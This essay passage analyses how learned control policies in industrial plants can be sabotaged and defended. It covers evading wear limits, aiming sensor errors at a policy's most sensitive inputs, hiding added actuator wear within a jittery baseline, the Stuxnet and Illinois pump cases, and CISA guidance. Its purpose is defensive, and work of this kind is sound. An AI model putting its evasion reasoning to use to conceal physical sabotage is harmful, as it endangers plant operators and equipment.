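An attacker can get around the limit in the last row by causing wear it doesn't cover, for example by changing the speed of a compressor when only its starts are limited. The limit itself also needs protection from tampering, and a hardwired timer is harder to alter than a number in the program that runs the policy.

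### Manipulated sensor readings

An attacker who can't change the policy may still be able to change its observations. Ahn and colleagues' bound on the command's response to sensor noise also applies to deliberate errors. A policy that wears out its actuators by responding to sensor noise will therefore also wear them out by responding to false readings, and making it less sensitive should reduce the wear from both.

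Testing a policy with random noise can make it look safer than it is, because much of the noise falls on observed quantities that hardly affect the command. For a policy with one command and n observed quantities, an error aimed at the most sensitive combination of quantities moves the command about √n times as far as a random error of the same size. With 30 quantities, that is about 5.5 times as far. The difference would usually be smaller for an attacker who controls only one sensor and so can't choose the combination freely.

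A smooth policy also doesn't protect against a constant sensor error. If the sensor in the gain example always reads 0.005 too high, the controller with either gain moves the plant until the reading is zero, which leaves the true deviation at −0.005. The smoother controller just gets there more slowly and with less wear.

Ahn and colleagues tested trained policies with random errors, not adversarial ones. They mention another method, SR²L, that searches during training for the small changes in the observation that affect the policy most. That is closer to what an attacker would do, but resistance to such changes doesn't by itself show that wear is reduced. The bound gives good reason to expect that sensitive policies amplify manipulated readings, but a separate test is needed to measure how much additional travel or heat this would cause in a real actuator.

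### Jitter and the attribution of damage

If a valve has always moved too much, a little extra movement is harder to notice. Suppose a smooth controller moves a valve by 10 full strokes on an average day, with a standard deviation of 1, and someone adds 5. The change stands out on the first day. Now suppose a jittery controller averages 100 strokes a day with a standard deviation of 20. For the average to rise by three times its own uncertainty, an engineer needs about

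(3 × 20 / 5)² = 144 days

of data, if the days are independent and the earlier average is well known. The figures are invented, but they show that the problem is the variation from day to day, not the jitter itself. If the controller moved the valve by almost exactly 100 strokes every day, the extra 5 would be obvious.

Damage has been hard to attribute at real plants. Stuxnet was malicious software that targeted industrial controllers, probably those of the centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant in Natanz. The security researcher Ralph Langner, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), writes that the attackers meant the damage to look like "reliability problems". He estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program* reports his view that the aim was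 to shorten the centrifuges' lives, not to destroy them all at once. This is Langner's interpretation of the software, and the attackers haven't confirmed it.

The centrifuges at Natanz already broke often, which made Stuxnet's effect difficult to measure. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, cite officials who put the normal failure rate at up to 10 per cent a year. At the peak of 8,692 installed centrifuges, that would be up to about 870 failures a year. The plant replaced about 1,000 in late 2009 or early 2010, more than normal failures would explain over so short a period. Albright and colleagues also considered faulty manufacture and concluded only that Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation.

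People can also mistake an ordinary equipment failure for an attack. In November 2011, a state intelligence centre in Illinois reported that an intruder with a Russian internet address had made a water utility's control system switch on and off until a pump burned out. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems, and the FBI examined the logs, inspected the equipment and interviewed staff, but found no evidence of an intrusion, according to ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011). A later news account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Hack Against SCADA System*, says that the pump had simply burned out and that the centre had wrongly connected the failure to a login from Russia months earlier.

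A chattering policy would also produce repeated switching, the alleged sign of the attack in Illinois. If a learned controller had run that pump, investigators might have found real switching in the logs and still had to work out who or what had caused it. But neither Natanz nor the Illinois utility is known to have used a learned controller. The cases show that ordinary failures can hide sabotage or be mistaken for it, but not whether a policy's jitter makes this more likely.

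A learned policy makes such an investigation easier because the same observation normally produces the same command. An engineer can feed the recorded observations into a trusted copy of the policy and compare its commands with those the actuator received. A difference would show that something had changed the policy or its commands. If the commands match, the policy caused the movement, though it may have been responding to false readings. The test works only if the plant has kept complete records where the attacker couldn't alter them.

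### Official guidance

Security agencies have begun to address some of these problems. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers AI in systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The voluntary guidance urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can grow before operators notice them. It advises operators to limit such control unless a person is involved, to set safe operating bounds, and to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.

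CISA recommends logging the inputs and outputs of AI components and giving the AI a log identity distinct from those of people and other machines. An investigator could then separate the policy's commands from an operator's and run the comparison with a trusted copy.

The advice on operating bounds is less specific. It doesn't set out limits on travel, starts or other accumulated wear, so a plant could follow it by bounding only value and rate. The guidance's detailed examples are of predictive maintenance, where the AI recommends repairs and doesn't move a valve. Human approval is also impractical for a policy that issues a command every second. A person could instead approve any increase in the daily travel allowance, and exceeding the allowance could trigger the return to conventional control.

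CISA also suggests that, as operators gain experience, software safety thresholds can shift from fixed setpoints towards anomaly detection, which looks for departures from normal behaviour. This could weaken protection against wear, because a detector calibrated on data from a jittery policy will treat the jitter as normal, along with any manipulation that stays within the same range. A fixed limit on travel or starts, based on what the equipment can withstand, doesn't have this problem.
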